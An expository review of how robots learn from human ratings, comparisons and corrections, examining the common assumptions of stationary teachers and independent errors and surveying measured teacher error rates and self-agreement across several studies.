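# Errors and shifting criteria in human teachers' feedback to robots

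## How robots learn from feedback and what they assume about the teacher

Robots can learn tasks from people who watch them and react. The person may press a key for "good" or "bad", pick the better of two attempts, or take hold of the robot's arm and move it. This kind of teaching needs no programming and often no skill at the task. Someone who can't fly a helicopter by remote control can usually tell whether it is flying well. In their survey of the field, *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022) count this openness to non-experts among the method's main advantages, but warn that human teachers "can be inconsistent and make mistakes".

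A learning algorithm turns a teacher's reactions into a rule for the robot's behaviour, so its designer has to assume something about how those reactions come about. Designers usually assume that the teacher wants the same thing throughout and that each mistake is random and independent of the others.

### The button-pressing arm

In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), a few people scored a simulated robot arm on whole attempts to push in a button. The task comes from MetaWorld, a collection of manipulation problems for testing learning algorithms. About three hundred scores were enough to train the arm well. Next to each new attempt, the screen showed four earlier ones with their scores to help people score consistently, a precaution that only makes sense if people's scores tend to drift.

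The *state* is the part of the current situation that matters for choosing what to do next, in this case the positions of the gripper and the button. An *action* is one move, such as two centimetres forward. The *policy* is the arm's rule for choosing an action in each state. It may involve chance, such as moving forward nine times in ten and left otherwise. A *trajectory* is a run of states and actions from start to finish. A *reward function* defines what the arm should achieve by scoring states, actions or whole trajectories, for instance ten points for a pressed button minus a tenth of a point per move. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function and the robot searches by trial and error for the policy that collects the most reward over time. When a human teaches the robot, nobody has written the reward function down, and an algorithm that works out from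 feedback what the teacher wants is called a *reward learner*.

Teachers give three main kinds of feedback. With *ratings*, also called evaluative feedback, the teacher judges what the arm just did, either as good or bad or as a number on a scale. With *comparisons*, the teacher picks the better of two trajectories. With *corrections*, the teacher changes the motion directly, for example by pushing the arm a little to the left, and the arm continues from there.

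### Two readings of a rating

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which learns to predict the teacher's rating for each action in each state. They reasoned that a person who rates a move has already considered where it leads, so the rating accounts for later effects and the robot need not add up future rewards. After each rating, the program subtracts its prediction from the rating and shifts the prediction by a small fraction of the difference. If the model predicts +0.2 for moving forward from a certain spot and the teacher gives +1, the error is 0.8, and with a step size of 0.1 the prediction rises, in the simplest case, to 0.28. The robot then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. The program makes no update when the teacher is silent, since the teacher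 may have looked away. Because people take a moment to react, the program spreads each rating over the moves that could have prompted it.

Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and by the third game it was clearing about 66 lines per game. A genetic algorithm without a teacher eventually cleared 586,103 lines per game, but it needed 3,000 games and had learned essentially nothing before game 500. Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, later moved TAMER to a wheeled robot called Nexi. One of the researchers taught it five behaviours, such as keeping a conversational distance, using +1 and −1 buttons on a presentation remote. Nexi's model predicted a rating by averaging over similar past situations, and it included more of them as it gained experience. The averaging was partly meant to keep a single mistaken button press from causing erratic behaviour.

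Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, read the same button presses as votes. "Good" is a vote that the action was the right one in that state, and "bad" is a vote that it was not. Let D be the number of positive votes minus the number of negative votes for one action in one state, and let C be the assumed chance that any single vote is correct. Then:

P(action is right) = C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

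If a teacher has approved of a forward move from one position three times and disapproved once, then D, the difference between the two counts, is 2. If the designer has set C, the assumed chance that a vote is correct, to 0.8, the probability that the move is right is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. With C set to 0.55, the same four votes give only 0.60. At C = 0.5 a vote carries no information, and the probability is 0.5 whatever the teacher does. For each action, the robot multiplies this probability by the one it has estimated from its own experience of reward, and it uses the results to choose its next move.

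The formula is Bayes' rule with even starting odds. If the move is right, the chance of p approvals and n disapprovals is proportional to C^p × (1 − C)^n; if it is wrong, the two exponents swap. Dividing both expressions by C^n × (1 − C)^n leaves only the difference p − n, which is D. So twelve approvals and ten disapprovals give the same probability as two approvals and no disapprovals. The order of the votes doesn't matter either. Ten approvals in the first minute and ten disapprovals in the second return the probability to its starting value of one half.

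### Comparisons, and why a push is one too

For comparisons the standard tool is the Boltzmann model, also known in this two-option form as the Bradley-Terry model. Let R(A) be the total reward of trajectory A under the reward function that the teacher has in mind. Then:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(bR(A)) / (exp(bR(A)) + exp(bR(B)))

The number b, called the *rationality parameter*, sets how strongly the teacher's choices depend on differences in reward. At b = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as b grows the teacher becomes almost certain to pick the better trajectory. If A is better by one point, a teacher with b = 1 chooses it 73% of the time and a teacher with b = 5 more than 99% of the time. The predictions depend only on b times the gap in reward, so halving b while doubling every reward leaves them unchanged.

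The Boltzmann model is a more believable account of error than policy shaping's constant C. Under policy shaping, the teacher is as likely to misjudge a move that smashes the gripper into the wall as one that is a millimetre off line. Under the Boltzmann model, errors become more likely as the options get closer in value. When the gap is a tenth of a point, the teacher with b = 5 picks the worse trajectory 38% of the time. But the errors are still independent, so if this teacher sees the same pair again, the chance of a wrong answer is again 38%, whether the previous answer was right or wrong.

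Designers can also fit b to the teacher instead of guessing it. In simulations for *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), this substantially improved the inferred reward even when the teachers were short-sighted and gave parts of each trajectory too little weight. The improvement held only for a limited range of short-sightedness.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the same formula applies to most other kinds of feedback. A person who pushes the arm has chosen that push from all possible pushes, including no push at all. Each possible push corresponds to a trajectory, which is the planned path bent smoothly to pass through the new point. The denominator then sums over all of these trajectories instead of two. For ratings, Jeon and colleagues treat "good" as a choice of the robot's trajectory over the one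 the teacher *expected*, and "bad" as the reverse, because earlier experiments had found that people reward and punish relative to their expectations. The expected trajectory exists only in the teacher's mind, and if it improves, the same movement can earn a different rating even though what the teacher wants hasn't changed.

### Stationary teachers and independent errors

Two assumptions hold these methods together.

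The teacher is *stationary* if the probability p(f | x) of giving feedback f to behaviour x stays the same throughout the teaching. This requires the teacher's goal, standard and pattern of errors to stay constant, even as the robot's behaviour changes.

Errors are *independent given the behaviour judged* if, once the goal and the judged behaviours are fixed, knowing that one piece of feedback was wrong says nothing about whether another was. In symbols, the chance of a whole series of feedback is a plain product:

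P(f1, …, fn | x1, …, xn, goal) = p(f1 | x1, goal) × … × p(fn | xn, goal)

A run of nearly tied comparisons will produce a run of errors, but this doesn't violate the assumption that errors are independent given the behaviour judged, because the closeness of the options explains the errors.

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) state both assumptions explicitly in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*. In their algorithm, SABL, the teacher compares the latest action with a fixed target policy, misjudges it with a fixed probability, and then decides whether to respond. They were mainly interested in that last step. Of the 227 participants they classified, 125 mostly rewarded correct actions and mostly stayed silent about wrong ones, so silence from those teachers meant "wrong". SABL models how teachers express their judgments in much more detail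 than how they misjudge. Griffith and colleagues use an even simpler model of error, assuming that the teacher knows the right answer and that all the noise enters between what the teacher means and what the robot receives.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that TAMER, SABL and policy shaping also require that the feedback on an action not depend on how well the robot currently performs. Their algorithm, COACH, drops that requirement.

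The designers knew that real people might not fit their assumptions. Knox and Stone suspected that the function TAMER learns is "a moving target", because trainers probably raise their standards as the robot improves. They had not tested this, but they recommended learning methods that can follow a changing target. Griffith and colleagues acknowledged that a static C may not be enough for real humans.

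Designers keep these assumptions largely because they are convenient. When the likelihoods of separate pieces of feedback can be multiplied together, each new piece updates the robot's belief with one multiplication, and the program doesn't need to record the order in which they came. Suppose the arm is comparing two hypotheses, that the teacher wants the button pressed quickly or gently. If each answer is twice as likely under "gently" as under "quickly", three such answers move the odds from even to eight to one in favor of "gently". Without independence, the designer would need a model of how every answer bears on every other, and without stationarity, a model of how the teacher changes over time. Both models would have to be fitted from scarce feedback.

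Assuming that a teacher's errors are independent is also attractive because more feedback then reduces their effect. If a teacher is right 80% of the time on each vote, one vote is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of five votes about 6% of the time, and a majority of fifteen about 0.4% of the time. For numerical ratings with independent errors that average out to zero, four times as many ratings halve the typical error of the mean. Griffith and colleagues could therefore state that, given enough time, a robot will have enough information to choose the optimal policy with probability 1, provided that the rate of feedback is positive and C, the probability that a piece of feedback is correct, is not one half.

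According to *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), reward learning still typically assumes a teacher who is optimal or "noisily optimal". The paper's own method gives each feature of the task a separate rationality value, because a person teaching an arm to carry coffee might protect the laptop but forget how close the mug gets to a bystander. The method still treats the person's true preferences as fixed and multiplies the probabilities of their answers.

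Testing reinforces the assumption that a teacher's errors are independent. Researchers often replace the person with a *simulated teacher*, a program that gives feedback according to a known reward function. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts a set of deliberately imperfect simulated teachers from an earlier benchmark, B-Pref, for its tests. One follows the Bradley-Terry formula, and another gives the wrong label with a set probability. These two make only the kind of independent errors that the learning algorithms already assume.

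A simpler way to relax the assumption of a fixed standard is to apply it only over short periods. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used ratings from 50 people who had watched simulated agents learn visual games. It compared ratings only within windows of ten consecutive judgements, about five seconds, and treated the person's standard as "approximately stationary" inside each window.

### Slips, habits, standards and goals

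Real teachers depart from a perfect one in at least four ways, and the models above cover only the mildest of them.

An *isolated slip* is a one-off mistake, such as pressing the wrong key, glancing away, or giving a rating so late that it applies to the next move. For example, a teacher might accidentally press "bad" as the arm moves towards the button, but rate the move correctly the next time. C and b describe this kind of error, and additional votes cancel it out.

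A *recurring error* is one that a teacher makes whenever the same kind of situation arises. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, give the example of a teacher who does not understand the joint limits of a robot arm. The teacher's feedback is fine far from the limits, but near them the teacher keeps approving short, efficient paths that the arm cannot safely follow. Such a teacher may be perfectly stationary and have perfect self-agreement, judging the same move wrongly in the same way every time. The assumption of independent errors still fails, at least for a learner that assumes one error rate everywhere, because one wrong vote near the joint limit makes the next one there more likely.

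*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) illustrates the same failure with a commuter who has three routes to work and takes route A, which is not the shortest, four days in a row. A Boltzmann model with a known reward function still predicts the shortest route, B, for day five, because in that model past choices carry no information about future ones. The example concerns people's own actions rather than their ratings of a robot, but the mathematics is the same.

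In a *shift of standard*, the goal stays the same but the teacher changes how good the behaviour must be to earn approval. Early on, the teacher praises the arm for drifting toward the button. Later, the same drift earns a "bad" because the teacher now expects a press. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of robots learning and asked how they would help. In some comments, participants compared the robot with its own past ("the robots aim has improved a lot"), and in others they judged it against the task ("it fails to even touch the box"). The participants could not intervene, so the study records how people judge robots, not what feedback they would have given. A teacher who compares a robot with its own past will rate the same move differently as the robot improves, which breaks stationarity.

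In a *change of goal*, the teacher decides halfway through that they want something different, such as a gentler press of the button or a press of the one next to it. Knox and Stone listed this freedom to change the desired policy among the expected benefits of teaching by feedback. Every vote may be correct for the goal the teacher had at the time, but the earlier votes apply to a task the teacher has since abandoned, and a learner that assumes the teacher's goal is fixed will keep counting them.

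A teacher may say "bad" to a move they called "good" ten minutes earlier because they made a mistake, raised their standard or changed the goal. The robot receives the same −1 in each case, so it may not be able to tell them apart.

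## How often teachers' feedback is wrong

In the studies that have counted errors, between about 5% and 52% of teachers' signals were wrong. The range is wide partly because tasks and people differ, and partly because researchers count errors differently.

To count a teacher's errors, experimenters need to know the right answers. They usually assign the task, so that the teacher's goal is clear, and then compute the best action in each state, either from a known solution or by training a program until it does the task well. They count feedback as correct when the teacher approves of a best action or disapproves of any other action, and as an error otherwise. This measures how often the teacher disagrees with the experimenters' answers, which can exclude some acceptable actions.

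### One right answer or several

Suppose a robot has to cross an open grid to the opposite corner, and moving right and moving down are equally good. Sahni, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, built several simulated teachers for grids like this. One approves of every optimal move, while another knows only one optimal policy and disapproves of every other move, including those that are just as good. In a state with four possible moves, two of them optimal, these teachers disagree about one move in four. So if the robot moves at random, a person who makes no mistakes would have an error rate of 25% when judged against the second teacher's feedback.

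Something like this probably happened in a study of the arcade game Pac-Man, *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015). In the study, 26 volunteers watched videos of the game and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. A simulated teacher judged the same actions using one policy that always won. On one board, a learner averaged 462 points over 1,000 games with the volunteers' judgements, 444 with the simulated teacher's and 426 with no teacher. On a second board, the scores were 413, 372 and 354.

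When the researchers examined the simulated teacher's feedback, they found that it had marked actions as wrong that belonged to other ways of winning. Judging the volunteers against it would have blamed them for the simulated teacher's mistakes. Sahni and colleagues point out that the experiment was not designed to test this explanation. Cederborg and colleagues assumed a human error rate of 30% rather than measuring one, by setting C, the assumed chance that a judgement is correct, to 0.7.

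### What to do with silence

The same volunteers gave no feedback on about 30% of actions, so the error rate also depends on whether silence counts as an error. If a teacher watches 100 moves, responds to 70 and gets 63 right, the error rate is 10% of the responses, or 37% of all moves when silence is counted as an error.

Some robots treat a teacher's silence as approval. In *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022) trained a robot arm that labels each of its steps as good until the teacher presses a button to object. This saves the teacher a lot of work. But the arm takes 20 steps a second, so a teacher who needs half a second to react leaves ten bad steps labelled as good, even without pressing a wrong button.

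### One signal in three

In *Teaching a Robot Tasks of Arbitrary Complexity via Human Feedback*, Wang, Trimbach and colleagues (2020) removed the problem of silence by making feedback compulsory. They recruited people online to teach a simulated robot in a five-by-five grid containing a table, a chair, a charger and a fridge. After each move, the robot waited until the participant clicked either "NICE MOVE :)" or "BAD MOVE :(". Of the 14,505 signals, 4,739 (32.7%) were wrong, more than the researchers had expected.

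With two buttons and no way to skip, someone clicking at random would be wrong half the time. An error rate of 32.7% is what you would get from a person who knew the answer for about 35% of the moves and guessed on the rest. This comparison shows how unreliable the participants were, though they may not have actually answered this way.

The answer key consisted of formulas in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for saying that something must happen eventually, always, or until something else happens. "Don't touch the table on your way to the charger" becomes "not at the table, until at the charger". In the first of two studies, 20 people each taught four simple tasks. In the second, 20 people each taught three complex missions, such as patrolling between the table and the fridge, by breaking each mission into simpler tasks and teaching those one at a time. They described these simpler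 tasks in plain English, and the researchers later translated the descriptions into logic. If a translation missed what the person meant, correct feedback would have counted as wrong.

### Counting strikes

The learner starts with a list of candidate tasks and works out which moves would be right under each. It adds a *strike* to every candidate that is inconsistent with the teacher's feedback, and treats the candidates with the fewest strikes as the leading group. Deleting a candidate at its first strike would be safe with a reliable teacher, but with an unreliable one it would sometimes remove the right task for good. With strikes, a candidate that drops out of the leading group because of one mistaken click can return once the candidates ahead of it get strikes too.

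The learner also chooses its moves to make the feedback informative. It looks for a move that is correct under as close to half of the leading candidates as possible, so that either answer counts against about half of them. If only "go to the table" and "go to the charger" are left, it will take a step that suits one and not the other.

Wang and colleagues proved that a simpler version of this procedure finds the right task if the teacher makes at most n errors. Let m be the number of moves within which any wrong candidate leads to at least one bad move. The robot acts out one candidate for m moves, repeats this 2n + 1 times, and counts the disapprovals. If the candidate is the right task, every disapproval is an error, so there are at most n. If it is wrong, the robot makes at least one bad move per run, or at least 2n + 1 in total. The teacher can mistakenly approve at most n of them, which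 leaves at least n + 1 disapprovals. A candidate with more than n disapprovals must therefore be wrong.

Each candidate's test uses (2n + 1)m signals, of which n may be errors, so the tolerable error rate is:

n / ((2n + 1)m) < 1/(2m)

The guarantee holds only for error rates below 10% if it takes five moves to expose a wrong candidate, and below 25% if it takes two. The measured rate of 32.7% would be within the limit only if a single move were always enough, so the proof doesn't really cover the people in the study.

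The practical algorithm can tolerate a higher rate of errors because each signal tests all the candidates at once. It therefore needs fewer signals overall, so the same n errors are a larger share of them. The proof also has to allow for the worst case, in which every error favors the same wrong candidate. Random errors do much less damage. If errors are independent and occur 32.7% of the time, then on moves where the right task and a particular wrong candidate disagree, the wrong candidate gets the strike 67.3% of the time. After fifteen such moves, it would have fewer strikes than the right task only about 8% of the time.

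People's errors were sometimes less scattered. When the task was to start at the fridge and stay there, some participants approved of the robot moving towards the fridge, and the learner failed.

### What the participants managed to teach

Even so, at least 60% of participants successfully taught each of the five complex missions. Teaching counted as successful if a perfect teacher of the intended task would approve at least 90% of the trained robot's moves. When the learned and intended tasks are both generated at random, that share averages 16%.

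The threshold is easier to meet than it looks. "Go to the charger" and "go to the charger without touching the table" have a similarity of 0.98 because they call for nearly the same move in every square, so a robot that had learned nothing about avoiding the table would pass. The 60% figure therefore shows that most participants got the robot to move about correctly, but it is weaker evidence that the robot learned every condition in the instruction.

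Teaching in stages seems to have helped. In 25 of 59 runs, the robot learned the final mission better than at least one of the steps leading up to it, so poor learning at an early step did not always prevent better learning later. In the first study, teachers who succeeded in at least three of their four rounds also picked up the robot and put it somewhere else 21 times on average, compared with 9 for the others. A new starting square gives the learner new moves on which the remaining candidates differ.

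Wang and colleagues also compared their learner with TAMER and COACH in simulation, using one teacher that was always right and another that erred at the measured rate of 32.7%. On the four simple tasks, their learner needed far less feedback than either, and the gap widened when the teacher made mistakes. On the five complex missions, TAMER and COACH learned nothing usable, while their learner succeeded by splitting the missions into parts.

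The comparison somewhat favoured the strike learner, because all four simple tasks were already on its list and it only had to pick the right one. TAMER and COACH had to learn the behaviour from feedback on individual states and actions, although the researchers gave them a record of which objects the robot had visited. The result is good evidence that a short list of candidate tasks protects a learner against errors, but weaker evidence of how the strike learner would do if the teacher wanted something that wasn't on the list and couldn't be built from it.

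### Judging a real arm

In *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs*, Huang, Aronson and Short (2024) measured people's feedback to a physical robot, a Kinova arm that held a plastic cup and had to place it over a small stationary robot. The arm could move in four directions or lower the cup. The researchers recruited 24 people on campus, nearly all with little or no experience of robots, and analysed the data from 22. Each person spent about 20 minutes watching ten attempts and pressing one button on a controller for good moves and another for bad ones.

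Their definition of accuracy is strict:

accuracy = number of moves that received correct feedback / number of all moves

A move counts against the teacher if it got no feedback or equal numbers of good and bad presses. About half of the participants left some moves without feedback, so for them this figure is lower than the share of their presses that were right.

Two other choices affect the result. First, to allow for slow reactions, the researchers counted a press towards a move if it came at any time up to one second after the move ended. Most moves lasted about 1.2 seconds, so a press during the first second of one move also counted towards the move before it. Second, the answer key was the best action according to a trained program. If the target was ahead and to the left, a person might reasonably approve of either direction, but the key allowed only one. Huang and colleagues suspect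 that people's feedback differed from the key because they had their own criteria and objectives.

They plotted each person's accuracy but gave no average. Accuracy varied more from person to person than strictness or the tendency to praise did. The participants were poor judges of their own accuracy. After the session, each adjusted the settings of a simulated teacher until it gave feedback the way they thought they had. Eight of the 22 set its accuracy to 0.99 or higher. The rank correlation between actual and self-reported accuracy was 0.332, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.131). A sample of 22 is too small to rule out a moderate link, but on this evidence a designer who needs a value for C shouldn't get it by asking the teacher. Participants were better at judging how positive they had been, with a correlation of 0.634 (p = 0.002).

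Some of this overconfidence may come from the definition. A person who chose 0.99 was probably thinking about the buttons they had pressed, but the researchers' formula also penalized them for buttons they hadn't pressed.

### Right answers that arrive late

The highest error rate comes from *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), even though its participants had just been told the solution. Twenty students with no background in machine learning helped a program with Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill and has to rock back and forth to gain speed. The best policy is simply to accelerate in whichever direction the car is already moving. After the researchers explained this to all the students, ten rated the car's last action as right or wrong, and the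 other ten recommended the next one, left or right.

*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that recommendations were correct 94.87% of the time and ratings 48.47%. The group giving ratings had about ten times the error rate of the group giving recommendations, although both had received the same explanation.

The researchers' best guess is that the ratings came too late. Students had 500 milliseconds to respond to each step, and the program credited a late press to the following step. A late "go right" recommendation usually does no harm, because the best action stays the same until the car turns round. But an untrained car acts largely at random, so a late "good" rating may be credited to a different action from the one the student meant. The errors fit this explanation, since the recommendations were least accurate in the middle of the valley, where the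 best action changes.

A quick calculation supports this explanation. On average, 66% of the ratings were positive. Suppose the ratings were unrelated to the actions that the program matched them to. If the car took the best action between a third and a half of the time, 45% to 50% of the ratings would then be correct, which is where the measured figure lies. So the students may have judged the car quite well, and the program may have lost nearly all the information in their ratings. However, the students gave advice on only 9.15 steps each on average, so the two percentages together rest on fewer than 200 key presses.

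*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* then used these rates for its "realistic" simulated teachers, which meant simulating a timing problem as random mistakes. For a "pessimistic" teacher, it halved the accuracy of the ratings to about 24%. With only two possible ratings, the pessimistic teacher is more informative than the realistic one, because a learner given the accuracy rate could reverse every rating and be right 76% of the time.

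### When the machine misreads the teacher

If lateness explains the Mountain Car ratings, the program that matched presses to actions caused most of the apparent teacher error. *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2020) separated the teacher's errors from the program's much more carefully, in a system where the teacher doesn't press anything.

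Eight people made hand gestures to a robot arm, which had to learn which of its movements went with which gesture. The feedback came from electrodes on the person's scalp. When people see something go wrong, their brains produce a characteristic response called an *error-related potential*. After each movement, a program called a decoder tried to detect this response. The arm received a reward of 1 if the decoder found no such response and a penalty of 0.25 if it found one. The researchers also filmed the sessions so they could compare the gesture the person made, the gesture the sensor recorded, the movement the arm chose and the decoder's output.

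In Kim and colleagues' study, the decoder was wrong on 23.1% of trials when the robot arm had no prior training, and on 12.8% when it had already learned a few gestures. The hand sensor misrecorded the gesture on just under 6% of trials in both cases. Kim and colleagues asked participants how often they had missed what the arm did, concluded that such lapses were rare, and left them out of the analysis. These are therefore rates of machine error, calculated on the assumption that the participants were right. Wang and colleagues instead attributed every mismatch to the teacher.

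Even with film, the two are sometimes hard to tell apart. Some participants began to close their hands partway through a gesture without noticing, and the sensor then registered a different gesture. Two misreadings can also cancel out. For example, a person may signal "left", the sensor records "right", and the arm moves left. The person is satisfied, but the decoder wrongly detects an error. The arm then correctly learns that moving left is the wrong response to "right".

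The decoder was worse at noticing bad movements than at recognising good ones, which helps explain the difference between 23.1% and 12.8%. It missed 37% of the arm's mistakes when the arm started from nothing and 29% when it had a head start, but its false alarm rates on correct movements were only 14% and 11%. An arm starting from nothing makes more mistakes, about 32% of its movements against 13%, so more of its movements are of the kind the decoder most often misjudges. Bad feedback also makes the arm learn more slowly, which keeps its mistakes frequent for longer. Similarly, a person giving feedback by button press who is better at spotting good moves than bad ones will seem to become more accurate as the robot improves, without having become a better teacher.

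Newer systems still misinterpret people's input. In *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), 12 adults used speech and pointing to work with a robot to find hidden objects. Over 469 inputs, the rate of serious speech recognition errors was 6.4%, the system misidentified the purpose of 15.1% of utterances, and 13.6% of pointing gestures were incorrect. The participants were collaborating with the robot, not teaching it, but a robot that received feedback through speech and pointing would be subject to the same errors.

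Unlike a button, a decoder can supply a probability along with its answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) criticises earlier systems for discarding this information by reducing brain signals to yes or no. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) used the probability as the reward, so that an uncertain reading had less effect than a confident one. It tested twelve separately trained decoders and found that even moderately accurate ones helped a robot learn to manipulate objects faster.

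### The rates side by side

| Study | Task | Feedback | What counted as correct | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Simulated robot in a grid | Good or bad, compulsory after every move | The researchers' translation of the task into logic | 32.7% |
| *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* | Simulated car in a valley | Right or wrong, optional, within about 500 ms | The known best policy; silence left out | 51.5% |
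| Same study, other group | Same | Recommended next action | Same | 5.1% |
| Huang and colleagues | Real arm placing a cup | Good or bad, optional | A trained program's best action; silence counted as wrong | Plotted per person, no average |
| Cederborg and colleagues | Pac-Man videos | Correct or bad, optional | None | Not measured; 30% assumed |
| Kim and colleagues | Real arm responding to gestures | Brain signals | Whether the movement matched the filmed gesture | 23.1% or 12.8%, by the decoder |

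The three measured human error rates average just under 30%, almost exactly what Cederborg and colleagues assumed, but the match is a coincidence. One rate comes from people who had to answer even when they had no idea, another probably reflects mostly late feedback, and the third is for recommendations, which a half-second delay barely affects. The robots also showed their teachers very different mixtures of good and bad behaviour, and the mixture alone can change the error rate.

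Separate rates for how often a teacher criticizes good actions and how often the teacher praises bad ones would carry over better from one robot to another. Sahni and colleagues built such a pair into their learner, with a 70% chance of praise for an optimal action and a 60% chance of criticism for any other, but they chose those numbers by hand.

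## How often teachers contradict their own earlier ratings

Measuring a teacher's error rate accurately requires a reliable answer key. Experimenters can instead show a teacher the same robot behaviour twice, without mentioning the repeat, and check whether the two ratings match. The share of pairs that match is the teacher's *self-agreement*. If someone calls a move good and fifteen minutes later calls the same move bad, they made a mistake at least once or their criteria changed.

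Survey statisticians have used this method for decades. Biemer, in *Simple Response Variance* (2004), traces its theory to a 1964 paper by Hansen, Hurwitz and Pritzker, which the US Census Bureau drew on when it reinterviewed people to check its data. In their model, each person answers a yes-or-no question as if tossing a weighted coin. The coin nearly always lands the same way for someone with a clear answer and is closer to fair for someone who wavers.

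### A hundred clips, shown twice

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, applied the method to a real robot arm pressing a green button. They recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each person watched 200 three-second clips and rated each one before seeing the next. Each clip showed a single move of about four or five centimetres. Half of the people clicked "good" or "bad", and the other half chose a number from 0 to 10.

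The second hundred clips were identical to the first. The participants didn't know this, and three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand didn't notice. Each set of a hundred showed six attempts by a partly trained robot, three of them successful. Yu and colleagues chose an easy task to minimize inconsistency caused by confusion about the goal, and they first showed everyone a video of a person pressing the button.

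People who rated clips as good or bad matched their own earlier ratings 76.3% of the time on average. People who used the 0-to-10 scale gave exactly the same number only 25.2% of the time, but they came within one point 58.2% of the time and within two points 77.7%. When ratings within two points counted as agreement, the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.775). Yu and colleagues concluded that numerical ratings are not inherently worse.

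However, a two-point tolerance makes chance agreement much more likely. The table compares the observed figures with those of two imaginary raters who ignore the clips. One picks any number from 0 to 10 at random, and the other picks at random from five neighbouring numbers, such as 5 to 9.

| Tolerance | Observed | Random, 0 to 10 | Random, five neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 25.2% | 9.1% | 20% |
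| Within 1 | 58.2% | 25.6% | 52% |
| Within 2 | 77.7% | 40.5% | 76% |

The participants were far more consistent than someone choosing at random from the whole scale, but only slightly more consistent than someone choosing at random from five neighbouring numbers. A person who always rates close to 7 will therefore look consistent even without watching the robot. The participants' ratings carried some information, since robots later learned from them, but these percentages don't show how much.

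The good-or-bad ratings have a milder version of the same problem. Someone who clicks "good" at random on half the clips will agree with themselves 50% of the time, and someone who does so on 80% of them will agree 68% of the time. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's *kappa*:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. An observed agreement of 76.3% gives a kappa of 0.53 if the person approves of half the clips, but only 0.26 if they approve of 80%.

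### Ratings that moved together

If contradictions were independent mistakes, they would mostly cancel out. A teacher who changed ten ratings from good to bad would change about ten others from bad to good, and the average rating would hardly change.

Yu and colleagues found that the average ratings of 74 of the 90 participants shifted between the two sets. Of those 74, 48 became more generous and 26 became stricter. They counted a shift when the share of "good" ratings changed by more than 5 percentage points, or when the average numerical rating changed by more than half a point.

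Some of these shifts are bound to be chance, but even if all 45 participants in the good-or-bad group had clicked at random, only about 20 would have crossed the 5-point line, and 33 did. The researchers also tested whether each person's two sets of ratings differed significantly, correcting for the number of tests. The ratings differed significantly for 15 of the 45 people giving good-or-bad ratings and 27 of the 45 giving numbers. With that correction, chance alone would usually produce no significant differences.

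These people changed how they rated the robot even though it behaved exactly the same in both halves, which is direct evidence against the stationary teacher. Yu and colleagues suggest that participants may have expected the robot to do well because the task was simple, but the study didn't test why ratings changed.

The larger count for numerical ratings doesn't necessarily mean that those people changed their minds more. An eleven-point scale records a change when someone moves from 6 to 7 on most clips, but the same person might have clicked "good" both times.

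### From self-agreement to an error rate

With some assumptions, self-agreement can be converted into an error rate. Suppose each clip has one right rating, and the teacher gives the wrong one with probability e, independently each time and equally often for good and bad moves. The two ratings match if both are right or both are wrong:

self-agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for the smaller value of e gives:

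e = (1 − √(2 × self-agreement − 1)) / 2

For a self-agreement of 76.3%, the square root is about 0.725, and e is about 13.7%. The equation has a second solution, 86.3%, because a teacher who is wrong that often would be just as consistent as one who is wrong 13.7% of the time.

Wang and colleagues' grid-world teachers had an error rate of 32.7%. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed with their own earlier ratings about 56% of the time (0.673² + 0.327²). Yu's participants were much more consistent than that, but not necessarily more accurate.

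A participant who misreads the instructions and thinks the arm should stay away from the button will disapprove of every move towards it both times they rate it. Their self-agreement and error rate will both be 100%. A teacher who misunderstands 30 of the 100 clips, judges the other 70 correctly and never slips will be wrong 30% of the time and still agree with themselves perfectly.

Biemer warns of this problem in surveys, where people may misread a question the same way twice or simply repeat an answer they remember. Let r be the correlation between errors in the first and second rating. The share of ratings that disagree is then:

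disagreement = 2e(1 − e)(1 − r)

When r = 0, the errors are independent. When r = 0.46, a teacher with an error rate of 32.7% would have a self-agreement of about 76%, almost exactly what Yu and colleagues measured. That figure could therefore come from a teacher who makes occasional slips or from one who is wrong a third of the time, but often in the same places.

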